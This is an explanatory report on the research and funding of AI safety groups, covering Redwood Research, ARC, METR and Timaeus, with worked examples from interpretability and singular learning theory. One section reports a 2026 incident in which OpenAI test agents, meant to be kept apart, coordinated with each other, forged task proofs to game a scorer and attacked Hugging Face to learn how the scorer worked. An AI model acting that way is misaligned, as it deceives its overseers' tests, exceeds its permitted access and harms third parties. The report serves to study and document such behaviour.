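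As an invented example, suppose two features share one dimension and cause errors of 2(1 − C₁)² and (1 − C₂)². Extra capacity reduces the first error at a rate of 4(1 − C₁) and the second at a rate of 2(1 − C₂). With C₁ + C₂ = 1, the total error is lowest when these rates are equal, at C₁ = 2/3 and C₂ = 1/3, so the more important feature gets the larger share. Both features get a share because each gains less as its capacity increases. If the gains grew instead, the best choice would be to give the whole dimension to the more important feature and drop the other.

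The team used a one-layer model whose neurons square their inputs, which let them work out the best allocation of dimensions exactly, by algebra, for any sparsity and importance. The most important features get a dimension each, less important ones share dimensions, and the least important get none. This neatly explains a pattern that Elhage and colleagues had mostly found by training networks, but as with other toy models, the result may not hold for larger networks.

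### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Redwood's best-known interpretability result is about GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues tried to explain how the model finishes one kind of sentence. For example, after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. They chose this task partly because a simple procedure solves it: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one left.

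GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. The model keeps a long list of numbers for each word, and an attention head adds to the list for one word by copying information from earlier words. It selects those words by comparing a "query" from the later word with a "key" from each earlier word. After the last layer, the model converts the list for the final word into a score, called a logit, for every possible next word.

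On 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. The right name's logit averaged 3.56 higher, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 between the two names. The average probability of the right name was only 49 per cent, because many other words can follow "gave a drink to".

The team needed a way to switch off part of the model without breaking the rest. Setting a head's output to zero gave noisy results, possibly because later layers rely on its usual value, so they replaced the output with its average over sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". The average keeps the information that a name belongs in a certain place, but not which name it is or whether it has occurred before.

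The researchers developed a method called path patching to find the attention heads that contributed to the answer, working backwards from the model's output. They ran the model on an original sentence and on a version with three random names. Then they ran the original again, replacing one head's output with its output from the random version, but only along the direct path from that head to the final logits. If the gap between the logits for "Mary" and "John" shrank, that head had been directly helping the model produce the answer.

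Three heads in the last few layers had a large effect. On average they directed 59 per cent of their attention to the right name, and the more attention they gave a name, the more they raised its score. To check whether they copied names in general, the team calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five results more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Wang and colleagues called these heads "name movers". To find out what directed the name movers' attention to "Mary", they patched paths into those heads' queries, then kept working backwards until they had identified 26 heads of seven types.

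| Type of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token | Detects at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
| Previous token | Copies information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction | Uses that copy to detect the repetition by a second route |
| S-inhibition | Keeps the name movers from attending to "John" |
| Name mover | Copies "Mary" to the output |
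| Negative name mover | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Copies "Mary" if the ordinary name movers are switched off |

A person designing the model would have had little reason to include the last two types. The team guessed that negative name movers make the model less confident, which lowers its loss when it is wrong. The backup heads are a more serious problem for the method because they have little effect until an experimenter disables something else. Someone who switches off one head at a time and ignores those whose removal does no harm can easily miss them.

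For this reason Wang and colleagues set three tests for a circuit, the part of a network that produces some behaviour. It has to perform the task about as well as the whole model (faithfulness), include everything the model uses for the task (completeness) and include nothing irrelevant (minimality). Their circuit did much better than a simpler one that was also faithful, but it failed the hardest versions of the tests. They studied only attention heads, although the model also has layers called MLPs between the attention layers. When they switched off every MLP after the first, the model could no longer do the task. The 26 heads therefore explain how information about the names moves through the model, but not what the MLPs contribute.

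Researchers still use the circuit as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the task because GPT-2 small sometimes fails it, scoring 79.7 per cent in that study, and because earlier work is available for comparison. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints GPT-5's account of the circuit, which correctly describes the name movers and S-inhibition heads but wrongly credits the discovery to Anthropic. Because the circuit is well known, a model may recite the published answer without analysing anything, which makes the circuit less useful for testing automated researchers.

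### Causal scrubbing

A convincing explanation of a network can be wrong, and the tests above still depended on someone choosing sensible experiments. At the end of 2022 Redwood published causal scrubbing, a general procedure for testing such explanations. The researcher first writes the hypothesis as a diagram that shows, for each part of the network, which properties of the input its output is supposed to depend on. The procedure then runs the network on a sentence and, working back from the answer to the input, replaces each part's output with its output on another, randomly chosen sentence that shares those properties. If the hypothesis is right, the replacements should not worsen the network's performance, because they change only what supposedly doesn't matter.

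Suppose someone thinks a certain head's output encodes only where the repeated name first occurred. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the repeated name is the second of the two. The procedure could replace the head's output on this sentence with its output on "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to", where the repeated name is also second. If the model then does worse at picking "Mary", the head's output probably also encoded the name "John", and the hypothesis is incomplete.

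The result is the percentage of the model's performance that the hypothesis accounts for. If the model's average error is normally 1.0, rises to 3.0 when its answers have nothing to do with the question, and is 1.4 after the replacements, the score is (3.0 − 1.4) / (3.0 − 1.0) = 80 per cent. This test makes it harder for researchers to fool themselves, but a good score doesn't prove a hypothesis, because two mistakes can cancel out. A vague hypothesis can also score well, since one that makes every part depend on the whole sentence leaves nothing to replace. Researchers also still have to think of the hypothesis, which was most of the work for the GPT-2 circuit.

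### Leaving interpretability

By the spring of 2023, only months after these publications, Redwood was winding down its interpretability work. Omega understood that it did not intend to continue for more than another six months, although it had recently brought in 30 to 50 junior people for a short interpretability programme. There may have been other reasons, but the circuit results make the decision easy to understand. The team had picked a convenient task in a small, old model and still could not explain it completely. An argument that a modern system is safe would have to cover behaviour that nobody picked in advance, in a vastly larger network. Wang and colleagues were more hopeful, and took their results as evidence that this kind of understanding is feasible for large models.

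Redwood now mainly studies how developers can detect and contain AI systems that deliberately act against them, as its *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* describes.

### The 2023 critique and the replies

*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* appeared in March 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Its authors included two technical safety researchers, one with more than four years' experience. They stayed anonymous because they thought signing their names would be professionally unwise, and they told readers not to assume they were unbiased. They had shown Redwood a draft.

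They thought Redwood had produced useful work, but too little for the money. The GPT-2 paper impressed them, but they ranked it no higher than two other papers. One, mostly by two independent researchers, studied how small networks learn arithmetic. The other, by two PhD students, was on finding the knowledge stored in a language model. They acknowledged that they had picked these two from the best work done outside the large labs. They also compared Redwood with the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a university group at Berkeley with about $3 million a year, and wrote that Redwood had 3.5 times CHAI's funding but had not produced 3.5 times as much work.

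That ratio is probably too high. It seems to be based on counting the whole 2022 grant as one year's research money, but the grant covered 18 months and about a third of Redwood's funding went to the Constellation office. On those assumptions, Redwood's research cost about $4.8 million a year, 1.6 times CHAI's budget. Omega estimated that it cost $6.6 million a year, 2.2 times CHAI's budget. The critics acknowledged that Redwood compared better by headcount, since only about half of CHAI's researchers worked on catastrophic risks. Much of the remaining difference is in pay, because a university can employ PhD students cheaply.

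Omega also criticized Redwood's lack of senior researchers. Its most experienced machine learning researcher had spent four years at OpenAI, roughly equivalent to a new PhD, and Shlegeris came from software engineering. Omega argued that experienced people would have known that researchers had tried for almost a decade to make models robust by adversarial training, with little success. They blamed this inexperience for at least two changes of direction that led to people losing their jobs. About ten people had left by then. Some candidates had also worked on trial for months before hearing whether they had a job, and the longest trial that the critics knew of lasted four months.

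Redwood's ties to Open Philanthropy were unusually close. According to Omega, one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives sat on Redwood's board, another board member was married to an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, and two of Redwood's leaders had current or past relationships with a different grantmaker there. Many Open Philanthropy staff worked in the Constellation office, and Open Philanthropy paid Redwood for this. The critics suspected that these ties had made it harder to judge the lab impartially. The ties also gave Redwood less reason to publish, because its main funder could just ask what it was doing. Much of Redwood's research had never been made public, so other donors had little to judge it by.

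Steinhardt, who had a stake as an adviser to Redwood and co-author of the GPT-2 paper, replied at length. He argued that the critics' method would make any ambitious research programme look bad in its early years, because a failure always seems predictable afterwards. Advisers had told him that several of his own most successful projects would fail. He thought the adversarial training problem was a good choice, but that Redwood spent too long on approaches it should have recognised within a month or two weren't working. He accepted that the team had lost weeks because it didn't know the literature. He also rated Shlegeris as equal to a research scientist at a top university, which led some of the critics to change their minds about Shlegeris.

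Other readers objected to the post's facts or form. One pointed out that Redwood was not Open Philanthropy's best-funded lab, because Open Philanthropy had once given $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. The critics corrected the text. The same reader thought it was normal and responsible for a large funder to have a board seat, since FTX investors without one had been unable to see what was happening. *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces* argued that people accused of incompetence or bad character should be able to know their accusers, and asked the critics to disclose their own conflicts of interest. Another commenter wanted suggestions for improvement. Omega replied that they had already spent at least 50 hours on the post, and that they regretted not showing the final version to readers outside Redwood.

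The comparison with investors addresses only part of the complaint. A board seat helps a funder notice trouble, but it does not make the funder impartial when a colleague's spouse or partner is asking for more money. But the critics did not show that any of these relationships had changed a grant, and people with no personal ties might also have backed a team that Christiano and others recommended. Redwood could hardly have stayed the same size without Open Philanthropy's money. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave another $5.3 million, half the 2022 amount, though the grant may also have covered a shorter period.

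### Investigating OpenAI in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood to examine how the agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who worked under contract to METR. Cotra had publicly endorsed Redwood at its launch, when she worked at Open Philanthropy.

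The agents were taking a test, ExploitGym, that required them to break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible. They soon worked out how to generate the proof without doing the task, but wrongly expected the automatic scorer to check their method. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked.

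This work was very different from studying attention heads. The investigators worked mainly from the messages and from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. This was too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

OpenAI paid no fee, but it provided free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by the investigators' estimate, and access to its premises for six days. It also set the scope, which excluded its own handling of the incident, and could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They stand by their findings but admit that, while drafting, they kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again.

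METR may have paid for Greenblatt's days under its contract with him, but Coefficient Giving's money keeps Redwood's staff employed between such jobs. Coefficient Giving mentions the investigation in explaining its new grant to the lab. Redwood therefore didn't need OpenAI as a customer, although Stan notes that future donations on this scale may depend on OpenAI and Anthropic selling shares to the public.

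## The Alignment Research Center and the collapse of FTX

Paul Christiano, one of the advisers who had reviewed MIRI's work, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, credits him with helping to pioneer the main technique that leading AI companies use to bring their models closer to human values. Like MIRI, ARC does theoretical research, but it studies the kind of neural networks that companies build rather than ideal reasoners.

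Researchers at the Alignment Research Center reject a proposed method as soon as they can think of a plausible way for it to fail eventually, so they can discard most ideas on paper. The center admits that this approach may miss methods that work only because real models have some helpful structure. The approach also costs little because it needs only a few mathematicians and very little computing.

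### Heuristic arguments

MIRI's logical induction showed how a reasoner could assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone proved them. ARC's researchers wanted a more specific method, one that would turn a given set of reasons into a best guess. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from a rule mathematicians already use informally. When they know the chances of A and B but nothing about how the two are related, they multiply those chances to estimate the chance of both. If someone later finds a connection, they revise the estimate.

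Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. The chance that a number near N is prime is roughly 1/ln N, which is about one in nine near 10,000. Under the presumption of independence, the chance that x and x + 2 are both prime is 1/(ln N)², or about one in 85. But if x is prime, it is almost certainly odd, so x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Other corrections lower the estimate, but with all the known corrections included, it is still about 30 per cent higher than the original.

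The same rule gives one in 85 for neighbours such as 10,006 and 10,007, which is badly wrong because one of any two neighbours is even. The original calculation could not have revealed this error, because it allows for chance but not for a connection that nobody has noticed yet.

Logic circuits make a simpler test. Take an invented one with three inputs, x, y and z, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Gate g₁ outputs 1 if x and y are both 1, and gate g₂ outputs 1 if x and z are both 1. The circuit outputs 1 if both gates do. Each gate outputs 1 a quarter of the time, so the first estimate for the circuit is

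1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16

Then someone notices that the gates share the input x. If x is 0, both gates output 0. If x is 1, the circuit outputs 1 whenever y and z are both 1, which happens a quarter of the time. The corrected estimate is

1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8

This is exactly right, since only one of the eight possible inputs works. You can also get it by adding the covariance of the two gates to the first estimate. The covariance measures how far the gates move together, and here it is also 1/16.

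If g₂ instead outputs 1 when x is 1 and y is 0, the first estimate is again 1/16, and noticing the shared x again raises it to 1/8. But the circuit can never output 1, because y would have to be both 1 and 0. The observation about x is correct, but it makes the estimate worse until someone also notices the shared y. Christiano and colleagues think that even a good method's estimates will sometimes get further from the truth when the method takes in a valid argument.

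With three binary inputs it is easier to check all eight cases, but nobody can check every possible input of SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles data into a 256-bit output. If every step behaves as though its inputs were independent, the chance that some 256-bit input produces all zeros is about 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a *heuristic estimator*, an efficient program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. They listed six properties it should have. For instance, its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates for the terms, and repeating an argument should not change the estimate. They knew of no program with all six properties and left finding one as an open problem. Jenner (2022) pointed out in *ARC paper* that the work isn't explicitly about AI alignment.

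*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) adapts a principle from the mathematician Timothy Gowers that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. On this view, if a circuit always outputs 1, there should be a short argument that makes this plausible. This matters for alignment because a neural network is also a long calculation, and "outputs 1" could be "does something catastrophic". If the same is true of networks, a developer could in theory find the reason for a dangerous behaviour without waiting to see it. Resolution, a newer lab, also plans to work on heuristic arguments.

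### Estimating without sampling

Researchers usually find out how a model behaves by running it on many inputs and averaging the results. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains what ARC wants to do instead. Suppose you want to know what fraction of the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors, and you find that 520 of the 1,000 you check do. Sampling would give an estimate of 52 per cent. ARC would start by presuming 50 per cent and treat the result as a fact about only those 1,000 numbers, so its estimate would hardly change. ARC calls this second kind of estimate *mechanistic*, meaning that it never assumes the unseen cases resemble the seen ones.

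That caution would be excessive for opinion polls, but a model may have learned to behave well whenever it is being tested. ARC hopes eventually to record each piece of a model's structure as it forms during training. It would use this record to estimate the chance of catastrophic behaviour, even if nobody had ever seen that behaviour, and then train the model to reduce that estimate.

All this depends on a conjecture called the *matching sampling principle*. It is roughly that, for any computing budget, some mechanistic method is at least as accurate as sampling if it gets suitable advice about the network's structure. ARC's researchers admit that this is bold. It would imply, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without having them play.

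The best evidence so far is Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP is a plain network in which every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next. The team set the weights at random and tried to estimate the average output over random inputs. They describe the activity in each layer by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are averages, the second-order ones are variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. For two neurons,

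E[XᵢXⱼ] = κ[Xᵢ] κ[Xⱼ] + κ[Xᵢ, Xⱼ]

where E means the average and κ a cumulant. This is the calculation that corrected the circuit. The first term presumes independence and the second adds the covariance. The algorithm works out how each layer changes the cumulants and carries them forward to the output. For a network n neurons wide, tracking cumulants up to order K leaves a mean squared error of roughly 1/nᴷ, so wide networks are easier.

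Wu and colleagues tested networks 256 neurons wide. With two hidden layers, or about 200,000 weights, sampling would have needed around 1,000 times as much computation to match their better algorithms. With four hidden layers, or about 330,000 weights, it would have needed 10 to 100 times as much. With eight, their algorithms began to do worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithms compare less well on running time, because most of it goes on steps the team has not yet made efficient.

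The most important result for safety is about rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the networks so that the output gave the probability of an event, and allowed their algorithm about as much computation as it would take to draw 5,695 samples. That many samples would usually include no examples of an event with a two-in-a-million chance, but the algorithm estimated such probabilities to within about 30 per cent.

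These networks are untrained, though, which makes the problem much easier. Random weights have little structure that would violate the presumption of independence, but training creates the kind of shared inputs that made the first estimate for the circuit inaccurate. The team used its method to train a small network to copy a larger random one. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because its guarantees no longer hold once the weights start to change.

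ARC has also opened the problem to outsiders through a contest it runs with AIcrowd. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* lists at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms for random networks. AIcrowd says the ultimate goal is to find methods for trained networks, which it calls "remarkably hard".

### Networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

*AlgZoo*, the Alignment Research Center's collection of tiny trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, shows how hard this is. ARC has spent the most time on a family of networks that read a sequence of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second-largest.

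| Hidden neurons | Numbers in sequence | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's understanding | Accuracy of a hand-built version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | About 1 error in 13,000 | Full | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less full | 99.99% |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Partial | 99%, with 22 hidden neurons |

The smallest case shows what a full explanation looks like. With two numbers, a and b, the second-largest is the smaller one. In ARC's hand-built version, the two hidden neurons hold ReLU(b − a) and ReLU(a − b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network scores the first position as the first neuron minus the second, which equals b − a, and gives the second position the opposite score. For the inputs 3 and 1, the neurons hold 0 and 2, the scores are −2 and 2, and the network correctly picks the second position.

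The trained network does nearly the same thing, but for some inputs it multiplies a and b by amounts that differ by about one part in 2,048. It therefore makes mistakes when a and b are almost equal. ARC used the size of this mismatch to calculate an error rate of about one in 13,000, which was very close to the measured rate. The calculation took a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

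ARC also checks whether an explanation is too long. It adds up how surprising each observation about the weights was and compares the total, in bits, with the amount of selection that training needed to produce the network. For the 10-parameter network, the total was about 40 bits, which ARC considers plausible. A researcher could "explain" a larger network by checking every case separately, but the total would soon exceed the information in the weights.

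The team worked out what five of the 16 hidden neurons do in the network with 432 parameters. One, for example, holds the largest number so far, excluding the most recent one. Most of the other eleven have denser connections, and the small approximations in the analysis begin to add up. The Alignment Research Center would regard it as a major breakthrough just to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. Large language models, which have billions of parameters, can easily do the same task, so anyone who hopes to understand them completely should presumably be able to understand a network with 432.

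The result is discouraging for a programme that began with heuristic arguments in 2022, although the Alignment Research Center (ARC) deserves credit for publishing it plainly. In his account of the agenda, the ARC researcher writes that his colleagues don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding a network's structure and using it to improve an estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". The agenda also faces a theoretical obstacle. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from the code beyond what the program does. If a network's weights could hide its workings in this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless. ARC therefore wants to watch the training, which would require access to the companies that do it.

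### Who pays for ARC

Open Philanthropy lists two general-support grants to ARC, $265,000 in March 2022 and $1.25 million over two years that November. Other sources of money were more important afterwards. ARC had revenue of $10.04 million in 2023, according to Cause IQ, which collects charities' tax data. Cause IQ also lists grants to ARC of $1.85 million from Founders Pledge and $1.5 million from Effective Ventures Foundation USA, both close to effective altruism.

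Much of that income may have been for a team within ARC that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, rather than for theory. ARC accepted donations on behalf of the team, which is now a separate nonprofit called METR. Grantable, another collector of tax data, shows that ARC made a single grant of $4.5 million in 2024 and that its assets fell by half, to $3.7 million. Grantable doesn't list the recipient, but METR is an obvious candidate, since it was becoming a separate organization at the time.

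ARC now has government money as well. Wu and colleagues acknowledge funding from the Alignment Project of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. One member of the team had a fellowship from the US National Science Foundation, and another acknowledges a US Department of Energy grant. A small theory group can evidently find backers outside the EA network, as ARC nearly had to do in 2022.

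### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, was a prominent supporter of effective altruism. In February 2022 the exchange's charitable foundation launched the Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects. According to the EA Forum's *Future Fund*, the fund originally planned to grant at least $100 million, and possibly as much as $1 billion, by the end of the year. Nick Beckstead ran the fund with Leopold Aschenbrenner, Avital Balwit, William MacAskill and Ketan Ramakrishnan.

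Estimates of how much the fund gave vary. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, counts $132 million in 262 grants during the first four months, including about $32 million for AI safety, while the EA Forum puts the fund's lifetime total at around $100 million. One figure may count money promised and the other money paid. By either estimate, the fund was less than a year old when it became one of the largest donors in a field that had depended heavily on Open Philanthropy.

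The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does technical research and helps to build up the field, received $6.5 million from Bankman-Fried's charities, and ARC received $1.25 million. Cornell University got $1.5 million for alignment research. The Future Fund also promised Redwood the $6.6 million that never arrived. (Anthropic received $500 million from FTX executives, but that was an investment.)

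FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the Future Fund's whole team resigned on the 10th. In an open letter, they wrote that they expected the fund to be unable to honour many grants it had committed to (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). Longterm Wiki estimates the unpaid promises to EA projects at about $160 million. Some groups had presumably hired people or signed leases because of these promises.

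Groups that had already received their money risked having to return it. Under US bankruptcy law, the people winding up a failed company can sue to recover money it gave away in the two years before it filed for bankruptcy, if the company intended to defraud its creditors, or if it was insolvent and got nothing of similar value in return. State laws often reach back further. Charities are vulnerable to these claims because, unlike suppliers, they have usually given the donor nothing in return. The Future Fund began less than two years before the bankruptcy filing, so every grant it had paid was at risk, including money that labs had already spent on salaries. The imaginary lab with $1.04 million in the bank could not have repaid a grant as large as ARC's.

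### The money that went back

Several recipients agreed to return the money. Stanford University decided to give back its FTX gifts after FTX's new managers sued Bankman-Fried's parents, both legal scholars who had taught there (Fortune, 2023). The managers put the gifts at about $5.5 million in the lawsuit, and Stanford said they were largely for pandemic prevention and research. In November 2023 ProPublica, a news organisation that also publishes charities' tax returns, agreed with FTX's managers to return a grant from the Bankman-Fried family's foundation. It had promised a year earlier to return the money once it was clear who should receive it.

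FTX's dealings with the Center for AI Safety were less friendly. During Bankman-Fried's trial in 2023, Nover reported in *Hard Numbers* that FTX's managers were investigating whether they could recover $6.5 million from the center. There was no settlement yet, but the sum was larger than the Stanford gifts, and a young nonprofit is much less able than Stanford to repay that much or fight over it in court.

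The Alignment Research Center (ARC) decided early to return its $1.25 million FTX grant. In *Funding from FTX*, it explained that the money morally, if not legally, belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. ARC set the money aside until it knew how to return it responsibly, but said it might reconsider if the customers were unexpectedly repaid in full. By 2024 it had returned the grant to the bankruptcy estate, minus its legal and administrative expenses.

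ARC called its own decision "particularly straightforward" because it had spent little of the money and had other supporters happy to replace it. It thought the moral question was harder for groups that had already spent their grants and had worse prospects of raising more, especially if they had spent the money on projects they would not otherwise have started. The distinction seems fair, because a lab that had already spent its grant would be repaying FTX's customers with money that later donors had given for research.

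Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* dates Open Philanthropy's $1.25 million grant to the month FTX collapsed. Open Philanthropy may have meant to replace the lost FTX money, since the sums match and ARC's remark about other supporters fits that explanation. But Open Philanthropy described the grant as following its support in March and did not mention FTX. Its investigations normally take one to three months, so staff may well have begun this one before anyone knew that FTX was in trouble, although they already knew ARC and could have worked faster than usual. Whatever the intention, the new grant must have made it easier for ARC to give up the FTX money.

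The Center for AI Safety also received a grant that month. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records $5.16 million, again without mentioning FTX, though this time the sum doesn't match what the FTX charities had given. Redwood's next grant from Open Philanthropy was smaller than its last. So at least two of the labs that had taken FTX money had another large donor at the right moment, but these grants don't amount to a general rescue, and individuals and new groups without existing ties to Open Philanthropy were surely in a harder position.

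### METR and money from AI companies

METR, the nonprofit that worked with Redwood's chief scientist to investigate OpenAI's agents in 2026, began as ARC's evaluations project under Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. It started using its new name while it was still part of ARC. *Donate to METR (formerly ARC Evaluations)* told donors that ARC expected to spend their gifts on METR, but that gifts made through the site were legally unrestricted. Donors who wanted to attach a condition to a gift of more than $10,000 had to write to ARC.

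METR took in $13.6 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, with 99.7 per cent of it from donations and none from selling services. It spent $8.2 million, roughly half of it on salaries. The remaining $5.4 million would have covered about eight months of spending at that rate. Barnes received about $173,000 from METR and another $76,000 from a related organisation, presumably ARC.

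A good part of METR's support has come through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. PulseAugur's *METR and RAND receive $38M from Audacious Project for AI safety evaluations*, a machine-written summary of METR's announcement, puts the total for METR and RAND at about $38 million and METR's share at about $17 million, enough for two years at its 2024 rate of spending. RAND, a policy research institute, was to study how people might misuse AI systems. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes METR's plan to use its share to test how well AI systems can act on their own.

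METR also names the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, people from the trading firm Jane Street and the UK AI Security Institute among its supporters. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has recommended grants to it, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. METR does not name Coefficient Giving as a donor. It has a wider range of backers than MIRI or Redwood, probably in part because its results are easier to judge. A foundation officer with no training in mathematics can understand a graph of the length of tasks AI systems can complete, but would struggle with cumulants.

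METR assesses AI companies' products, so accepting money from those companies would be an obvious conflict of interest. METR says it has never done so. Barnes once wrote that it was open to donations from the companies' individual employees, provided that senior decision-makers were excluded and that such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a frontier AI company, meaning one that develops the most advanced models.

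But METR does accept free use of the companies' models, for both research and formal evaluations. Barnes listed this among METR's conflicting incentives. METR can't pay salaries with free access, and it could hardly test a private model without the owner's permission. But a company that dislikes a report can make the next one more expensive or impossible. METR's policy is to disclose in its assessments any conflict it cannot remove.

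The ban on employees' gifts may also cost METR more in the future, because a growing share of the money available for AI safety belongs to people who own stock in the companies it assesses.

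## Timaeus: from a six-month project to a research lab

Timaeus started in 2023 with much less money than Redwood or the Alignment Research Center, and with a mathematical theory that two of its early supporters admitted they did not fully understand. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, had proposed using the theory to study how structure forms inside a neural network during training. He and three others, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, called this developmental interpretability, after developmental biology, which explains an animal by following the growth of its embryo. Timaeus wanted to study networks as they trained, rather than take apart a finished one as Redwood had done. In June 2026 the lab merged into Resolution, a new organisation with a $160 million grant.

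### The first grant

In the summer of 2023 the four asked for six months of funding on Manifund. They planned to look for phase transitions (sudden changes in what a network has learned) and write up the results as papers. They also wanted to pay someone to assess whether the research might help people build more powerful AI. They had no other funding yet, but had applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and to Lightspeed, another grant programme.

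According to Manifund's *What makes a good "regrant"?*, four regrantors gave $143,200. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, was the main funder, and Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch gave the rest. Hoogland (2026) lists payments on his Manifund profile that total $144,650, including one of $100,000, so other donors must have given about $1,450.

Kidd co-directs MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers where Hubinger had mentored Hoogland. Explaining his $20,000 grant, Kidd wrote that a single paper would cost about $40,000, roughly a year of a research assistant's time, and that the team needed more money within a week to hire another assistant. He thought Open Philanthropy and SFF were more reluctant to fund the project, or at least slower. He had read several of the founders' posts and watched their talks, but still didn't fully understand the research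 direction. He relied instead on what he had seen of Hoogland at MATS and on endorsements from Hubinger and others.

Timaeus announced its launch in October 2023, with Ashgro as its fiscal sponsor. Hoogland was executive director, van Wingerden ran operations and finances, and Gietelink Oldenziel handled strategy and outreach. Murfet had his university post. The Manifund money was the whole initial budget for a team of four, or about $6,000 per person per month for six months, before any spending on computing or travel.

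### How the theory weighs accuracy against complexity

Sumio Watanabe founded singular learning theory (SLT) to deal with models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings give the same behaviour. In the superposition model, for example, rotating all the feature directions together leaves every output unchanged, so the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found is one of a circle of equally good solutions. Classical statistics measures a model's complexity by counting its parameters, which makes little sense if many of them are redundant. SLT instead uses the volume of nearby parameter settings that work almost as well.

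If a model has a single weight w and its loss (average error) is w² above the minimum, w has to stay between −0.01 and 0.01 to keep the extra loss below 0.0001. If the extra loss is w⁴ instead, w can range from −0.1 to 0.1. When the tolerance is made a hundred times stricter, the first range shrinks to a tenth of its size, but the second only to about a third. In general, the room left at a small tolerance ε shrinks roughly like ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. It is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. A model with d parameters and no redundancy has λ = d/2, and redundancy makes λ smaller, so λ measures effective complexity.

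The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights and revises these probabilities as data arrive. After n data points, settings with loss L per point have a weight proportional to e^(−nL). Within any region, the settings that count are those within about 1/n of the best loss, and they take up a volume of about (1/n)^λ. Multiplying the two and taking the negative logarithm gives the region's free energy:

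F ≈ nL + λ log n

The learner puts most of its probability on the region with the lowest free energy. As the number of training examples (n) grows, the penalty for errors rises much faster than the penalty for complexity. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) describes the free energy formula as the deepest theorem of singular learning theory so far.

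Suppose one solution has λ = 2, and a more complex one has λ = 5 but a loss that is lower by 0.01 per data point. The complex solution wins once 0.01n is greater than 3 log n, which happens at about 2,300 data points.

| Data points (n) | Extra cost of the simple solution's errors (0.01n) | Extra cost of the complex solution (3 log n) | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 20.7 | 45,000 to 1 for the simple solution |
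| 2,000 | 20.0 | 22.8 | 16 to 1 for the simple solution |
| 2,326 | 23.3 | 23.3 | Even |
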